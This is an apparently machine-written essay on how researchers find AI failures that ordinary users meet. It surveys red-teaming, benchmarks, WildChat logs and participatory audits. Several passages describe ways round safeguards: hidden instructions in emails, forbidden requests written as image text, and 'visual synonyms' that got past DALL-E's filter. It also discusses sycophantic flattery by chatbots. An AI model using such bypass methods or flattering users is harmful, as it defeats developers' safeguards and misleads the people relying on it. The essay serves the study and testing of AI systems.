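# Finding the AI failures that users actually encounter

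## What a user-side failure is and who looks for it

Developers test AI systems before and after release. Much of this testing is red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to bring out harmful or faulty behaviour. Red-teamers usually play an opponent, such as someone who tries many wordings to get instructions for a weapon. But chatbots can also fail people who aren't attacking them, who want a recipe or help with a letter and may never notice that anything went wrong. Researchers disagree about how to find these failures, particularly about who or what should supply the tests.

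For example, Mery Caldass, a Spanish influencer planning a 2025 trip to Puerto Rico with her partner, asked ChatGPT whether they needed a visa, and it said no. According to NDTV's *Influencer Couple Misses Dream Vacation Flight After Following ChatGPT Advice*, the couple believed they were fully prepared and booked flights and hotels. Spanish citizens don't need a visa for Puerto Rico, but they do need an ESTA, an online authorisation to travel to US territory, and The Olive Press' *Don’t trust ChatGPT* (2025) reported that the couple were stranded at the airport. The story rests on Caldass's own account, so the exact wording of the exchange is uncertain. If it went as she described, someone reading the conversation would have seen a short question, a true answer and a satisfied user.

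### The usual tests

The phrase "red team" comes from the US military, which used it in the 1960s for staff who modelled Soviet behaviour. In AI, the term has a broader meaning. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compared six exercises and found no agreement on scope or method. Some testers looked for specific risks to national security, while others looked for any "harmful" behaviour. A US executive order, which the next administration revoked, described red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities", which would cover almost any test. Most of these uses involve a deliberate attempt to make the system fail.

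A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, used to compare AI systems. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) describes benchmarking as the default way to evaluate AI models and notes that most benchmarks for generative AI score single questions and answers in isolation. Its main criticism is that such tests leave out what people do with an answer. For example, "no" would have counted as correct on a benchmark question about visas for Puerto Rico.

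Companies with a product already in use can also run an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to one of two versions of the product and compares their responses, such as how many approve of an answer or come back the next day. Because the assignment is random, the company can attribute a difference in response to the difference between versions. But the response is only a stand-in for what happened to the user. Caldass, for example, might well have given her answer a thumbs-up on the day she booked.

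### What counts as a user-side failure

A user-side failure is an outcome that fails or harms a user during their own use of a system, whether or not anyone attacked it. The definition is based on what happened to the user, which distinguishes these failures from several things that testers count more often.

A user's successful jailbreak is not a user-side failure. Someone who pastes in text written to get round a model's restrictions, and receives the forbidden story he wanted, has defeated the developer's rules, but the system has not failed him. An outsider's attack can still cause a user-side failure, as when hidden instructions on a web page corrupt the summary a reader asked for. Microsoft's red team makes a similar distinction in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) between adversarial users, who set out to subvert a system, and benign users, who trigger harmful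 content by accident. The team adds that most AI safety research assumes hostile intent and overlooks accidental failures.

A wrong answer on a benchmark is also different from a user-side failure, because no user is involved. Such errors may predict trouble for users, but only loosely. For example, the visa answer was correct but left two people stranded at an airport, while a programmer who runs faulty code, sees the error message and gets a correction within a minute has lost very little.

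Users can be dissatisfied even when the AI has not failed. A tenant, for example, may resent being told, correctly, that the landlord is within his rights. Users also often show no overt reaction when the AI does fail. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) call these failures "invisible". They analysed records from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and estimate that invisible failures far outnumber visible ones. Complaints are therefore a poor guide to what went wrong and how much.

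A user misreading a correct answer is a borderline case under this definition. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by physicians, describes a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months. He arrived at an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, and spent three weeks in hospital. His blood bromide was more than 200 times the upper end of the normal range. He had read that bromide can replace chloride, but the physicians think this was probably meant for purposes such as cleaning. They never saw his conversation. When they put a similar question to ChatGPT 3.5, the reply included bromide and said that context matters, but it gave no specific health warning and did not ask why they wanted to know.

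If the man received much the same reply, he misread a statement that was true in chemistry as advice about food. The outcome harmed him in the course of his own use, so it counts as a user-side failure. Whether the company is to blame is a separate matter. In Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*, an OpenAI spokesperson answered a reporter's question by pointing to terms of service under which the product is not meant for treating any health condition. It is more useful for a tester to know whether a different reply would have prevented the harm. Here, a single question about what the substitute was for might have prevented it. The definition also covers cases in which the user ignores a plain warning, so it includes some failures that no developer could fix.

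A harmful answer is still a user-side failure if the user is pleased with it. The most common cause is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user instead of being accurate or giving useful criticism. For example, a woman might describe a weak business plan, be told that it is excellent, and put her savings into it partly because the praise pleased her. Someone else then has to judge whether the outcome was a harm, and she may disagree with them. It seems fair to ask whether she would still have been pleased had she known what the model left out, but a transcript rarely contains enough information to tell.

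Users can also provoke a failure by accident, when a spelling mistake or clumsy phrase causes the model to go wrong. This is still an ordinary user-side failure, because the definition doesn't depend on intent. Such failures are easy to miss in practice because accidents and attacks can look alike. Before they began, Potts and Sudhof removed conversations classified as adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable. This was a sensible way to exclude jailbreaks, but it also removed inputs too ambiguous to categorise, some of which presumably came from people who had worded a sincere request badly.

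### How often and how badly

Prevalence is the share of conversations or messages in which a given failure occurs. Severity is how much harm one occurrence does.

Estimates of how many failures users encounter depend on whether the failure rate is applied to conversations or messages. Potts and Sudhof calculate that if ChatGPT's failure rate fell to 1%, there would still be 26 million failures a day, based on the 2.6 billion messages it handled daily in June 2025. But they measured failure rates by conversation, and conversations in WildChat average about two and a half exchanges. If ChatGPT's are of similar length, a 1% rate would mean roughly 10 million conversations with failures a day.

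Ranking failures by prevalence gives a different list from ranking them by severity. Suppose, using invented figures, that one conversation in five produces an overlong answer that wastes a minute of the user's time, and one in a million puts somebody in hospital for three weeks. Over a billion conversations, users lose 200 million minutes to long answers, and a thousand people go to hospital. Multiplying prevalence by severity still doesn't give a satisfactory ranking. The thousand hospital stays add up to about 30 million minutes, so measured by time alone the long answers would be worse, which few people would accept. Data on conversations can't determine how many wasted minutes are as bad as a hospital stay, so someone has to decide.

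Severity is also the harder of the two to observe. A failure that occurs once in a million conversations has a better than one-in-three chance of being absent from a random sample of a million. The harm also often comes after the conversation has ended, at a check-in desk or three months later in an emergency department. Potts and Sudhof label a conversation "critical" when the task failed with confident, incorrect output that could mislead. They can judge only what the text might do to a reader, because a transcript doesn't record what happens afterwards.

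### WildChat

AI companies keep most of their conversation logs private, so outside researchers depend on a few public collections. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built one of these, *WildChat*, by offering two free chatbots, one running on GPT-3.5 Turbo and the other on GPT-4. They put the chatbots on Hugging Face Spaces, a site where developers host demonstration programs. Visitors needed no account, but before chatting they had to accept an agreement on the collection, use and sharing of their data, and then confirm in a second window that the researchers could publish it.

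From 9 April 2023 to 1 May 2024, the researchers gathered 1,039,785 conversations in 68 languages from 204,736 IP addresses. English makes up 53% of the exchanges. About three in five conversations consist of one request and one reply. Before release, the researchers removed names, phone numbers and similar details, and replaced each address with a scrambled code, keeping the user's country and state. GPT-3.5 models answered about three quarters of the conversations. Developers have long since replaced these models, and those that answered the rest, with stronger ones.

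These users are not representative of ChatGPT users, let alone of AI users in general. Zhao and colleagues note that visitors to Hugging Face probably work in or around IT, that links to the chatbots circulated on particular Reddit forums, and that anonymity may attract people who want to discuss topics they would avoid on a service that requires registration. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) adds that free access without a login may have drawn people on lower incomes, people in countries where ChatGPT is banned, and people keen to push the model towards prohibited content. About a quarter of the conversations came from Russia and China.

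The contents are also skewed, though not always in expected ways. OpenAI's moderation filter flagged 6% of user messages, about twice its rate in a sample from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another large public collection. Nearly nine in ten of the flagged messages were sexual. Creative writing and help with writing made up 62% of a sample of English conversations, and coding made up under 7%, although Zhao and colleagues had thought coding might be over-represented. *WildVis* (2024), which presents a tool for exploring such logs, shows a cluster of requests to write prompts for Midjourney, an image generator.

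WildChat-4.8M, a later and larger release, has its own problems. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports huge spikes in daily conversations late in the period and treats results about individual users with caution, because a person's conversations can be linked only through the scrambled address. WildChat is good evidence that a kind of user-side failure happens and of what it looks like. But a percentage from it describes WildChat's visitors and models, so applying it to another service requires further argument.

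### Where the tests should come from

Researchers look for such failures in four places. Some favour expert testers, who know how systems break and have the time to pursue complicated risks that a casual tester drops. Others would give much of the work to target users, the people a system is meant for or in fact reaches, because they know how a bad answer affects them. *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of red-teaming inside organisations, describes gaps between the risks that users need protection from and those that red teams can discover. A third group starts from records of real conversations. Sheahan's paper for OpenAI, *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (2026), argues that some failures arise only once a model meets the full range of real use, however extensive the testing beforehand. A fourth group relies on simulated users, language models that can play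 the user in a test conversation before any member of the public is exposed. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) takes a step that way by having a model rewrite test prompts from the standpoint of invented people, both experts and "regular AI users". Advocates disagree about what each kind of evidence can support, but few want to rely on one source alone. Schwartz and colleagues, for example, would use red-teaming to identify failures and field testing to learn how far they extend in regular use.

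The first of three questions is whether anyone can recognise a failure without asking the user. If a transcript is enough, a company can search millions of them by machine, but if it takes a conversation with someone like Caldass after her trip, the search is slow and the numbers stay small. The second is whether findings hold when the users change, for example from people trying a free demonstration site to hospital patients, or from a simulated person to a real one. The third is which measure counts when people say one thing and choose another. A man may say in a survey that he wants frank criticism (his stated preference) but keep returning to the chatbot that flatters him, which suggests a different, revealed preference. The flattering version would do better in an A/B test that tracked return visits.

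## The case for expert testers who attack the system

OpenAI has asked outside experts to attack its major models since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company runs these exercises. Microsoft's red team describes its own work in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*. Both papers are companies' accounts of their own practice, but they agree on the main steps.

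### How an exercise runs

An exercise begins with a list of risks. OpenAI's staff usually write the first version, because they have seen early test results and know what the new model is likely to do well. The outside experts then add to it. Ideally, each entry covers what the risk is, who faces it, and who or what poses it. For GPT-4, the company prioritised natural sciences, cybersecurity and power-seeking behaviour, among other areas. For DALL-E 3, misleading images and stereotypes mattered more. Microsoft's team starts with a possible harm and works backwards to how it could be caused. It also considers where customers will use the system, since the same model can do more damage summarising patient records than helping with a short story.

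The team then decides whom to imitate. If the product is an assistant that summarises emails, a tester might play a scammer who sends the user an email with hidden instructions to make the assistant show a malicious link. A "threat model" is a set of such assumptions about who might cause harm and how. Microsoft's version has an entry for the person the tester is playing, whether an attacker or an ordinary user.

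What testers find also depends on which version of the system they test. Testing a model without its safeguards shows what the model can do, but the public will never use that version. Testers who connect their own programs to the model can send prompts in bulk, while those who type into the finished app see something closer to what customers see.

Next, the testers write prompts. OpenAI lets some of them choose what to test and assigns others particular areas and threat models. The prompts can be simple. One model that Microsoft's testers tried usually refused typed requests for help with illegal activities, but often complied when they put the same instructions as text on an image.

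The testers save each prompt with the model's answer, name the type of risk, rate how serious it is and explain the rating. The company can use these records to repair the system and to build automatic tests for later versions. For example, OpenAI's testers got round DALL-E's ban on sexual images with "visual synonyms", descriptions of permitted things that look like forbidden ones. OpenAI strengthened DALL-E's defences before releasing it. At Microsoft, the red team finds the problems and the product teams are responsible for fixing them.

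### What experts can find

Experts can search for rare failures that ordinary users come across only by chance. For example, a chemist checking a model's laboratory advice could ask about each procedure in which a wrong temperature causes an explosion. She would also recognise a bad answer, whereas a student following the same instructions might not know that a step was missing and so could not report the problem, even if asked. OpenAI has used scientists in this way to check how well its o1 models wrote protocols for biological experiments and handled questions about lab safety.

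Experts can also test a system before it has any users. When OpenAI's testers spoke to GPT-4o, the model sometimes replied in an imitation of the speaker's voice, which nobody had intended. This could happen to someone asking about the weather. Older chat logs could not have revealed it, because they came from models that only exchanged text.

Feffer and colleagues' comparison of six red-teaming exercises gives this case some support. Crowdworkers, who had 30 to 50 minutes per task, tended to stick to risks where an attack worked quickly, and may have left harder ones untested. Experts explored their chosen risks in more detail. In all six exercises, red-teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. But the experts also had much more time, and two of the exercises lasted six or seven months. No exercise gave crowdworkers that much time and freedom,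 so the comparison cannot separate the effect of expertise from the effect of extra time.

Expert testing is also a poor way to measure how common a failure is. A tester who gets one dangerous answer from 500 prompts has learned that the failure exists. But he chose those prompts because he thought they might cause a failure, so one in 500 is not an estimate of how often users will encounter it. Advocates of replaying real conversations claim that their method gives a better estimate.

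### What practitioners say is missed

The method allows an expert to play an ordinary user, but two interview studies suggest that testers rarely design their tests around ordinary users.

For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or worked closely with it. They found participants through social networks and personal referrals. Few of the testers used research on users to decide which harms to look for. When asked whom they were trying to protect, the testers gave vague answers. One mentioned teenagers whose psychological state the system might affect, and another mentioned "only consumers" of the company's platform. One company put users on its red team, but it picked aggressive ones to help with the attacks.

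The paper's abstract also says that subtle risks to vulnerable users remain invisible until after release. The interviews give this claim little direct support. One participant described a survey suggesting that older people who receive false information from an AI system, such as a wrong weather alert, are unlikely to trust it again. But the paper doesn't trace any failure in a released product back to a test that should have caught it.

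For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who had made or reused red-teaming datasets, which are collections of prompts meant to draw out harmful answers. They searched public sites for such datasets, ranked the creators by measures such as downloads and citations, and invited 76 people, of whom 22 accepted. Twenty of the 22 saw red-teaming as a search for as many different prompts as possible that break the model. The researchers concluded that these practitioners overlooked the context of use, the type of interaction and the particular user.

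19 participants tested only conversations with a single request and reply. About three in five WildChat conversations are that short, so these tests may cover more of ordinary use than it seems. But they can't reveal a failure that builds up over many messages, such as a chatbot gradually encouraging a false belief.

Participants tended to think about risks to people in general, without asking how those risks might differ for a child or an older adult. Yet one participant's example shows how much the user can matter. A model was asked in English and in Chinese whether using a phone for a long time would affect the user's eyesight. The English reply warned that it would inevitably ruin the user's vision and added a sarcastic remark about going blind. The Chinese reply dismissed the worry and encouraged the user to carry on. The question was ordinary, and a tester working in only one language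 would have seen only one of the two failures.

Interviews are limited evidence here because they record what people say about their work. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by reading participants' papers and dataset descriptions beforehand and asking about specific decisions. But neither study counted the failures that tests had missed, so neither shows how large the gap is.

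The samples are also narrow. More than half of the interviewees in China had less than a year's experience of red-teaming. The 22 dataset practitioners all came from computer science, and 15 were PhD students. Only three of the 16 people invited from industry agreed to take part. These accounts may not describe what happens at OpenAI or Microsoft. Better evidence is hard to get, partly because non-disclosure agreements often hide the work from outsiders, as Zhang, Shaw and colleagues (2024) note in *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming*.

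### How a list of risks leaves people out

The interviews are more useful for showing how the tests come to leave users out. The people who list the risks have certain situations in mind, and the testers then write prompts for those situations.

The man who replaced his table salt with sodium bromide ended up in hospital, possibly because he took a model's chemistry answer as advice about food. A tester working from a list with an entry for "poisons" would probably play someone who wanted to hurt another person, ask how to obtain a poison, and record a pass when the model refused. To find the failure in this case, the tester would have had to imagine someone on a diet who misunderstands a chemistry answer.

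The same thing can happen when testers judge the answers. One participant in the study by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues used OpenAI's moderation filter to pick out hostile prompts from collections of short conversations, then kept only those whose answers a second program, Llama Guard, marked as harmful. The first filter would almost certainly not have picked out Caldass's question about visas, and Llama Guard would not have marked the answer "no" as harmful.

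Lists also spread from one project to the next. Ten of the 22 practitioners reused existing datasets and often adopted the definitions of harm that came with them. One said that most of his data concerned illegal advice because he thought this was the most important and "most straightforward" kind. Another found that a popular dataset of more than 100 harmful actions mostly repeated the same ones in different words. People who built datasets from scratch had to make similar choices. One team, for example, included only the social stigmas that seemed reasonable to its own members and to people living in the United States.

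Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, compare this with the early years of social media, when companies relied on their own engineers and other employees to judge harmful posts and often underestimated the harms faced by women and by racial and sexual minorities. Their essay presents no new data on red teams, but the comparison seems apt when a company's own staff write the first list.

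### Why organisations don't correct the lists

Testers might notice that a list is too narrow and still be unable to change it. In *Organization Matters*, 11 participants said red-teaming began only after the software had been built, and four said it sometimes began just before release. By then, fixing a flaw that requires a new design is expensive. One tester's boss hinted on the fifth day that the defending engineers should win, to avoid trouble later. When another team exposed a basic flaw in a weather-prediction system, furious managers ordered the team to stop.

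Both of those cases involved attacks, but late testing is probably an even bigger obstacle to fixing failures that come up in ordinary use. A company can sometimes block a jailbreak with a filter, but training a chatbot to ask why someone wants a substitute for chloride changes how it behaves with many other customers, some of whom will find the extra question annoying.

Regulation can narrow the tests further. A risk-management expert who tested a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms, and his job was to see whether he could get the chatbot to repeat them. An engineer at a shopping platform said her company would settle for being the second least compliant in its industry, since regulators were unlikely to single it out. A company with that attitude has little reason to look for failures that regulators are not looking for, such as bad travel advice.

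Testers also have reasons to prefer unusual attacks. A manager told the same risk-management expert to use his imagination, reasoning that engineers would already have blocked any strategy described online. One researcher whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed disliked rewriting prompts because he felt it contributed little to the technology. He would presumably like checking whether a chatbot gives sensible answers to thousands of dull questions even less.

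Many testers also lack the standing to insist on changes. One project in China had six junior testers and 17 senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. Even experienced teams may have limited influence over a launch. All six exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined found problematic behaviour, but none led the developer to withhold the model. The developers proposed or made fixes, but often disclosed too little for outsiders to tell whether these had worked.

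### Better lists and more experts

Defenders of expert testing can reply that these faults lie in how organisations use the method, and that better lists and a wider range of experts would correct them. Some existing guidance already encourages such changes. Ahmad and colleagues suggest asking where a model's scientific limitations might be dangerous if someone relied on it in a high-stakes setting. A checklist that Feffer and colleagues propose for future exercises mentions spelling errors that make a model behave unpredictably, a kind of accident that ordinary users have. OpenAI says in *Red Teaming Network*, a call for outside testers, that experts help it develop lists of risks for their fields.

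Another advantage of lists is that a company can reuse them. A doctor who has treated bromide poisoning could add one line about salt substitutes, and testers could then check every new model for the same mistake with little effort.

Some evidence suggests that experts find things a company's staff might miss, but it is mostly examples chosen by the companies, and it doesn't show whether adding experts reduces the number of failures that reach users. The interviews also suggest that bringing in experts is less common than the guidance implies. None of the 22 dataset practitioners had worked with an expert from outside computer science on red-teaming, although a few had done so on other projects. OpenAI recruited more than 50 outside experts to test GPT-4, but according to Gillespie and colleagues, they came mainly from cybersecurity and from trust and safety, the field that deals with abuse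 of online services.

Having the right expert may not be enough either. One engineer interviewed for *Organization Matters* worked on a therapy chatbot, and his company invited psychologists to advise on it. They recommended standard questionnaires, which were sound, but users often felt confused or dissatisfied when an AI sent them one. Long questionnaires made some users anxious or resistant, so the company shortened them. This is one engineer's account, but it suggests that a psychologist who knows patients well may not know how the same people will behave with a chatbot.

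Researchers can also write the list after the tests. One participant in the study by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues fixed 22 categories of risk in advance, while another collected examples of what people had done with a chatbot and then sorted them into six types. Sorting afterwards leaves room for risks that nobody had predicted, although the researcher still has to decide what each example shows. The results also depend on whose conversations the researcher collects. The people in this case were trying to get round the chatbot's rules, as are most participants in public red-teaming events, so even a list written afterwards would mainly have recorded attacks.

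## The case for tests designed with the people who will use the system

Twitter used to crop photographs automatically in people's feeds. When a researcher named Madland posted a picture of himself with a Black colleague, the algorithm kept Madland and cut out the colleague. After Madland posted about this, other users started uploading pictures to see whether the algorithm favoured white faces. Some found more examples, while others posted evidence against it. Twitter said it had tested the algorithm for bias before using it.

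*Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) describes everyday audits, in which people notice harmful behaviour in a system they already use and investigate it themselves. An audit starts when one person sees something odd and tells others. Together they suggest explanations and test them. Ideally, the company then fixes the problem, though some audits end before that.

Small business owners, for example, worked together to check whether Yelp's review filter was biased against firms that didn't advertise with it. A programmer named Alciné found that Google Photos had labelled his Black friends as "gorillas". Shen and colleagues also describe a company team that spent months reducing racial and gender bias in software that captions images. The team learned only after release that the software labelled mosques and synagogues as "churches".

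These cases show that users sometimes find what a company's tests missed, but they don't show how often. All of them became public, and nobody counted the harms that users failed to notice. The people who started the audits weren't all typical users. In at least six cases they were researchers, programmers or artists, who probably knew how to test a suspicion and had an audience for it. The failures were also fairly easy to see once someone looked, since a missing face is easier to notice than a missing travel authorisation.

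### What users know

People who want users to help design tests usually start by claiming that some harms can be recognised only by people who experience them. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which members of a stereotyped group rated the same conversations as more harmful than outsiders did. This supports a weaker claim, that insiders notice some harms sooner or take them more seriously. Outsiders may still understand a harm once someone explains it. The weaker claim is enough to justify involving users, because testers who don't recognise a harm need someone to explain it to them.

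The argument also relies on users knowing about situations that testers don't imagine. The team that worked on image captions presumably knew about mosques but hadn't thought to check what the software would call one. A Muslim user would find out as soon as they tried it on photographs of a family wedding at a mosque.

If both claims are true, it seems to follow that such people should help write the tests and the criteria for judging the answers. But a person can be a good source of tests without being able to tell whether the system passed them. The man who poisoned himself with sodium bromide, for example, asked a question that few testers would probably have thought of, but he would have been a poor judge of the answer.

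People also don't always use what they know. In *WeAudit*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) watched 11 people aged 18 to 80 look for harmful biases in an image generator. Most of them didn't draw on their own lives until the researchers told them to. They also struggled to explain what was wrong with a picture, even when they sensed a problem. One person noticed that all the "poor people" in a set of images wore the same style of dress, but wasn't sure how to explain why that was wrong.

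### How much users get to decide

Developers can involve users to different degrees. Suppose a charity is building a chatbot for tenants. It could invite some tenants to try prompts for an afternoon, which might reveal that the chatbot misunderstands local words for an eviction notice. It could also ask them to judge the answers, and they might say that a legally correct letter is too aggressive to send to a landlord who lives downstairs. If tenants set the criteria, they might insist that every answer mention the deadline for replying. If they choose what to test, they might ignore the advice and ask who can read what they type.

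In participatory red-teaming, members of an affected group write the tests, judge the answers, or both. A project can therefore be participatory even if the developer decides which risks to look for and what counts as passing.

Public red-teaming events involve many more people, but they aren't a substitute for target users. At DEF CON, a hacking conference, more than 2,000 hackers, students and researchers attacked chatbots from Meta, Google, OpenAI and other companies, according to *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026). They got around the models' restrictions and obtained instructions for illicit behaviour. Many probably used chatbots in their own lives, so they were target users in a sense. But they had come to attack the models, and the event left out people who would never attend a hacking conference. Twenty of a pharmacy's older customers might be more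 useful for testing its chatbot than another thousand volunteers.

### WeAudit

WeAudit is a website for user-engaged auditing, in which an AI system's ordinary users check it in an organised way, with tools and support from practitioners. Deng and colleagues designed it after talking to the 11 people above and to seven industry practitioners. Its process has two loops, Investigate and Deliberate, which together contain six activities.

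Users first explore by trying prompts that might produce something harmful. To help them, the site offers examples from earlier expert audits and a chart of what other users have already covered. Users then inspect the images, usually with the results of two prompts side by side. One report came from a student known in the study as F17, who saw nothing wrong with the pictures for "Pakistani people" until they appeared next to those for "Indian people", which were of much better quality.

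Next, users draw on their own experience to reflect on what the difference means, and write a report. They describe what they saw, why it could be harmful and to whom, and what the images would look like if someone fixed the problem. F17 wrote that the difference was "unfair for people like me who come from Pakistan". Users can also tick a box to say that a report concerns their own identity.

Reflecting and reporting belong to both loops, because the report gives other people something to deliberate about. They can discuss it on a forum. Separate volunteers or paid workers can also verify it by saying whether it is clear and whether they understand why the reporter found the images harmful. The discussion or the verification can give someone an idea for a new prompt, which starts the investigation again.

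Deng and colleagues tried the site with 45 students, who tested the image generator Stable Diffusion for 40 minutes and submitted 164 reports. Three quarters of the reports compared two prompts. Several students said they had noticed a harm only when they looked back through earlier results. This suggests comparing images helped, but the study had no group working without the site, so it can't show how much.

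The students' choice of topics was less encouraging. Race and gender accounted for 69% of the labels they used for affected groups, and no report dealt with both education and disability. The examples they saw may partly explain this. One student read an example comparing "professional" with "unprofessional" hairstyles and immediately reported a difference between professional and unprofessional head-shots. Students who read more examples also reported more harms per prompt, but they often submitted direct variations on what they had read. The chart of neglected topics helped a little, and 12 students said it encouraged them to try something less common. Still, asking users for tests doesn't guarantee that they will cover unfamiliar topics, especially after a presentation on familiar kinds of bias.

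### Samiksha: from outreach to test questions

Samiksha, a project on health chatbots in India, gave local organisations and chatbot users more influence over the content of a test. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) describes how it worked. The researchers came from Microsoft Research India; the Collective Intelligence Project, which tries to involve the public in AI governance; and Karya, which provides paid digital work to people with few opportunities.

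The researchers began by emailing health organisations that work closely with local communities. Five agreed to take part, four of which had already deployed chatbots. The researchers had planned to ask each organisation for example questions and ideal answers, but soon switched to freer conversations, which made better use of the organisations' limited time. The organisations described what people ask, what a good reply looks like, and what had gone wrong before. One had built a chatbot that health workers ignored because they preferred to ask a colleague or search the web.

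The researchers sorted their notes into eight topics, such as maternal health and care for older relatives, plus a category for everything else. They wrote example questions for the topics and gave them to 15 paid workers, five each for Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. The workers had to write questions they would ask a doctor, nurse or pharmacist, with enough context to make them realistic. Coordinators sent back questions that sounded like a textbook. The workers produced 810 questions, 270 in each language.

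Many of these questions would be hard for outsiders to think of. One person had heard that eating papaya leaves helps with dengue and wanted to know if it was true. Another asked what to do when older women at home say a newborn should be breastfed immediately but the hospital's doctors prevent it. An answer that gave only the medical facts might be correct but not help her decide what to say to the older women or the doctors.

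The workers also translated and adapted 260 real questions from the log of an existing chatbot, but the researchers left these out of the evaluation. Many came from longer conversations and made little sense on their own, and some mentioned medicines or government schemes that didn't carry over to another language or region. The invented questions, however, tended to be less urgent than the ones people ask in practice, and an example about snakebites led to several questions about rat bites.

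Hamna and colleagues turned the organisations' advice into four criteria for judging answers. An answer should be clear and fluent, relevant and helpful, seemingly accurate, and complete without being too long. Twenty-three native speakers, 12 of whom had helped write the questions, then rated answers from three models and recorded spoken explanations.

The test omitted some of the organisations' most useful advice. They had said that a chatbot should begin by asking for missing details, because people often leave out something important. Doing so might have helped the man who wanted a substitute for chloride. But the test gave each model one question and accepted one answer, and none of the four criteria covered whether the model had tried to find out more. Although the communities' representatives had influenced the criteria, the researchers' choice of format limited which of their suggestions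 the test could include.

Raters also found accuracy hard to judge, even though the researchers asked only for a general impression. The raters were more confident about clarity and relevance. Hamna and colleagues recommend that experts judge accuracy and safety using separate criteria.

### Asking people to test for prejudice against themselves

In South Korea, people use the derogatory term *jibangdae* for universities outside the Seoul area, and often assume their graduates are less able. Kim and colleagues asked 20 students and graduates of these universities to bring out this prejudice in chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini. Each participant had 45 minutes, optional prompt templates, and a choice of model.

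Participants made 82 attempts, many based on their own experience, and judged 52 of them successful. One had worked as a private tutor and heard that parents in some areas wanted only graduates of prestigious universities. He asked the model to imagine such a parent gossiping about a tutor after an interview, and the model added that the tutor looked shabby and lacked confidence. Participants believed that outsiders couldn't have asked such good follow-up questions, but the study didn't include any outsiders.

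The most common strategy, used in 37 attempts, was to have the model play a prejudiced character. An insult given on request isn't necessarily a failure that users would otherwise encounter, so other findings are more relevant. Participants most often objected to answers that assumed, sometimes in quite polite language, that regional universities were inferior or that those in Seoul were superior. They also objected when a model described discrimination as a fact of life that graduates simply had to overcome. A student asking for career advice could easily receive an answer like that, and a filter for offensive words would miss it.

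Participants' distress and negative feelings rose sharply over the session. They also became more conscious of stigma, and their esteem for their group fell, though their individual self-esteem didn't change significantly. Five participants had reactions worrying enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. One felt that the whole world was speaking through the model, because its training data came from society at large. Another, whose attacks all failed, felt ashamed of trying to get a chatbot to say that he was inferior.

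These effects are a serious objection to participatory red-teaming on prejudice, because they fall on the people it is supposed to protect. Distress rose even though the researchers excluded seven applicants who showed signs of trauma, had someone trained in counselling watch for distress, let people stop at any time with full pay, and ended with a breathing exercise and a debriefing. Because there was no comparison group, the study can't show whether these precautions helped, or how much worse it is to read prejudice about oneself than about others. The researchers also didn't follow up with participants, so nobody knows how long the effects lasted.

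Kim and colleagues reply that most participants valued the experience and wanted to take part again. Fourteen of the 20 said 45 minutes was too short. That is a good reason to let willing people do this work, but a weaker reason to think it harmless, since people can value something that hurts them. The researchers suggest that participants could also earn credit for collecting answers that handle the subject well, which would reduce the harm without losing much. Some participants found such answers comforting, and developers need them anyway.

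Much participatory testing wouldn't involve this kind of exposure at all. Writing questions about dengue is unlikely to hurt anybody.

### Dividing the work with AI

Another way to reduce the burden is to give some of the work to AI. Park and colleagues built a system for testing a shopping chatbot. An AI model suggests messages to send, but the human tester chooses or edits them and reads the replies without AI help. A second program then marks possible failures and a third drafts a report, and the tester checks both. A fourth sorts the finished reports automatically, and the company's staff decide which ones matter.

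In one of the suggested messages, someone whose mother can't afford her medication asks which supplements could manage her blood sugar instead. The question is realistic and the person asking isn't attacking the system, so the method can produce tests for failures that ordinary users encounter.

Park and colleagues tried the system with 71 students, most of whom had never done red-teaming. Each spent 12 minutes with the AI's help and 12 without. The average success rate was 4.0% without help and 14.2% with it, although 35 students found no failures either way. The students decided for themselves what counted as a success, and when they had help, a program pointed out possible failures before they decided. Some of the increase may therefore come from students judging more strictly.

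The AI's help also changed how much the students contributed. They submitted 150 of the 160 reports it drafted without editing them, and one student admitted, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it". If users are involved because they notice things a model doesn't, a report they haven't edited is much less useful. The suggested messages seem safer because testers can ignore them, but some students said they began to write in the same style. As a group, the students had covered every type of attack without the AI's help, and the AI mainly led each student to try more of them.

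The categories are also a problem because they cover only attacks. Each message was labelled with the type of attack it used, and messages that fitted none went under "Other". These included ordinary shopping requests like those real customers send all day, such as one for shampoo to repair damaged hair and one for a gift under $50.

### Who takes part, and for whom

All of these groups were small, and most were unusual in some way. WeAudit's 45 testers were university students, whom Deng and colleagues chose partly to avoid burdening marginalised communities with an early version. Samiksha's 15 question writers were between 19 and 36, all but one had studied beyond high school, and all used chatbots regularly. They wrote on behalf of a much wider public, including older people and people who had never used a chatbot.

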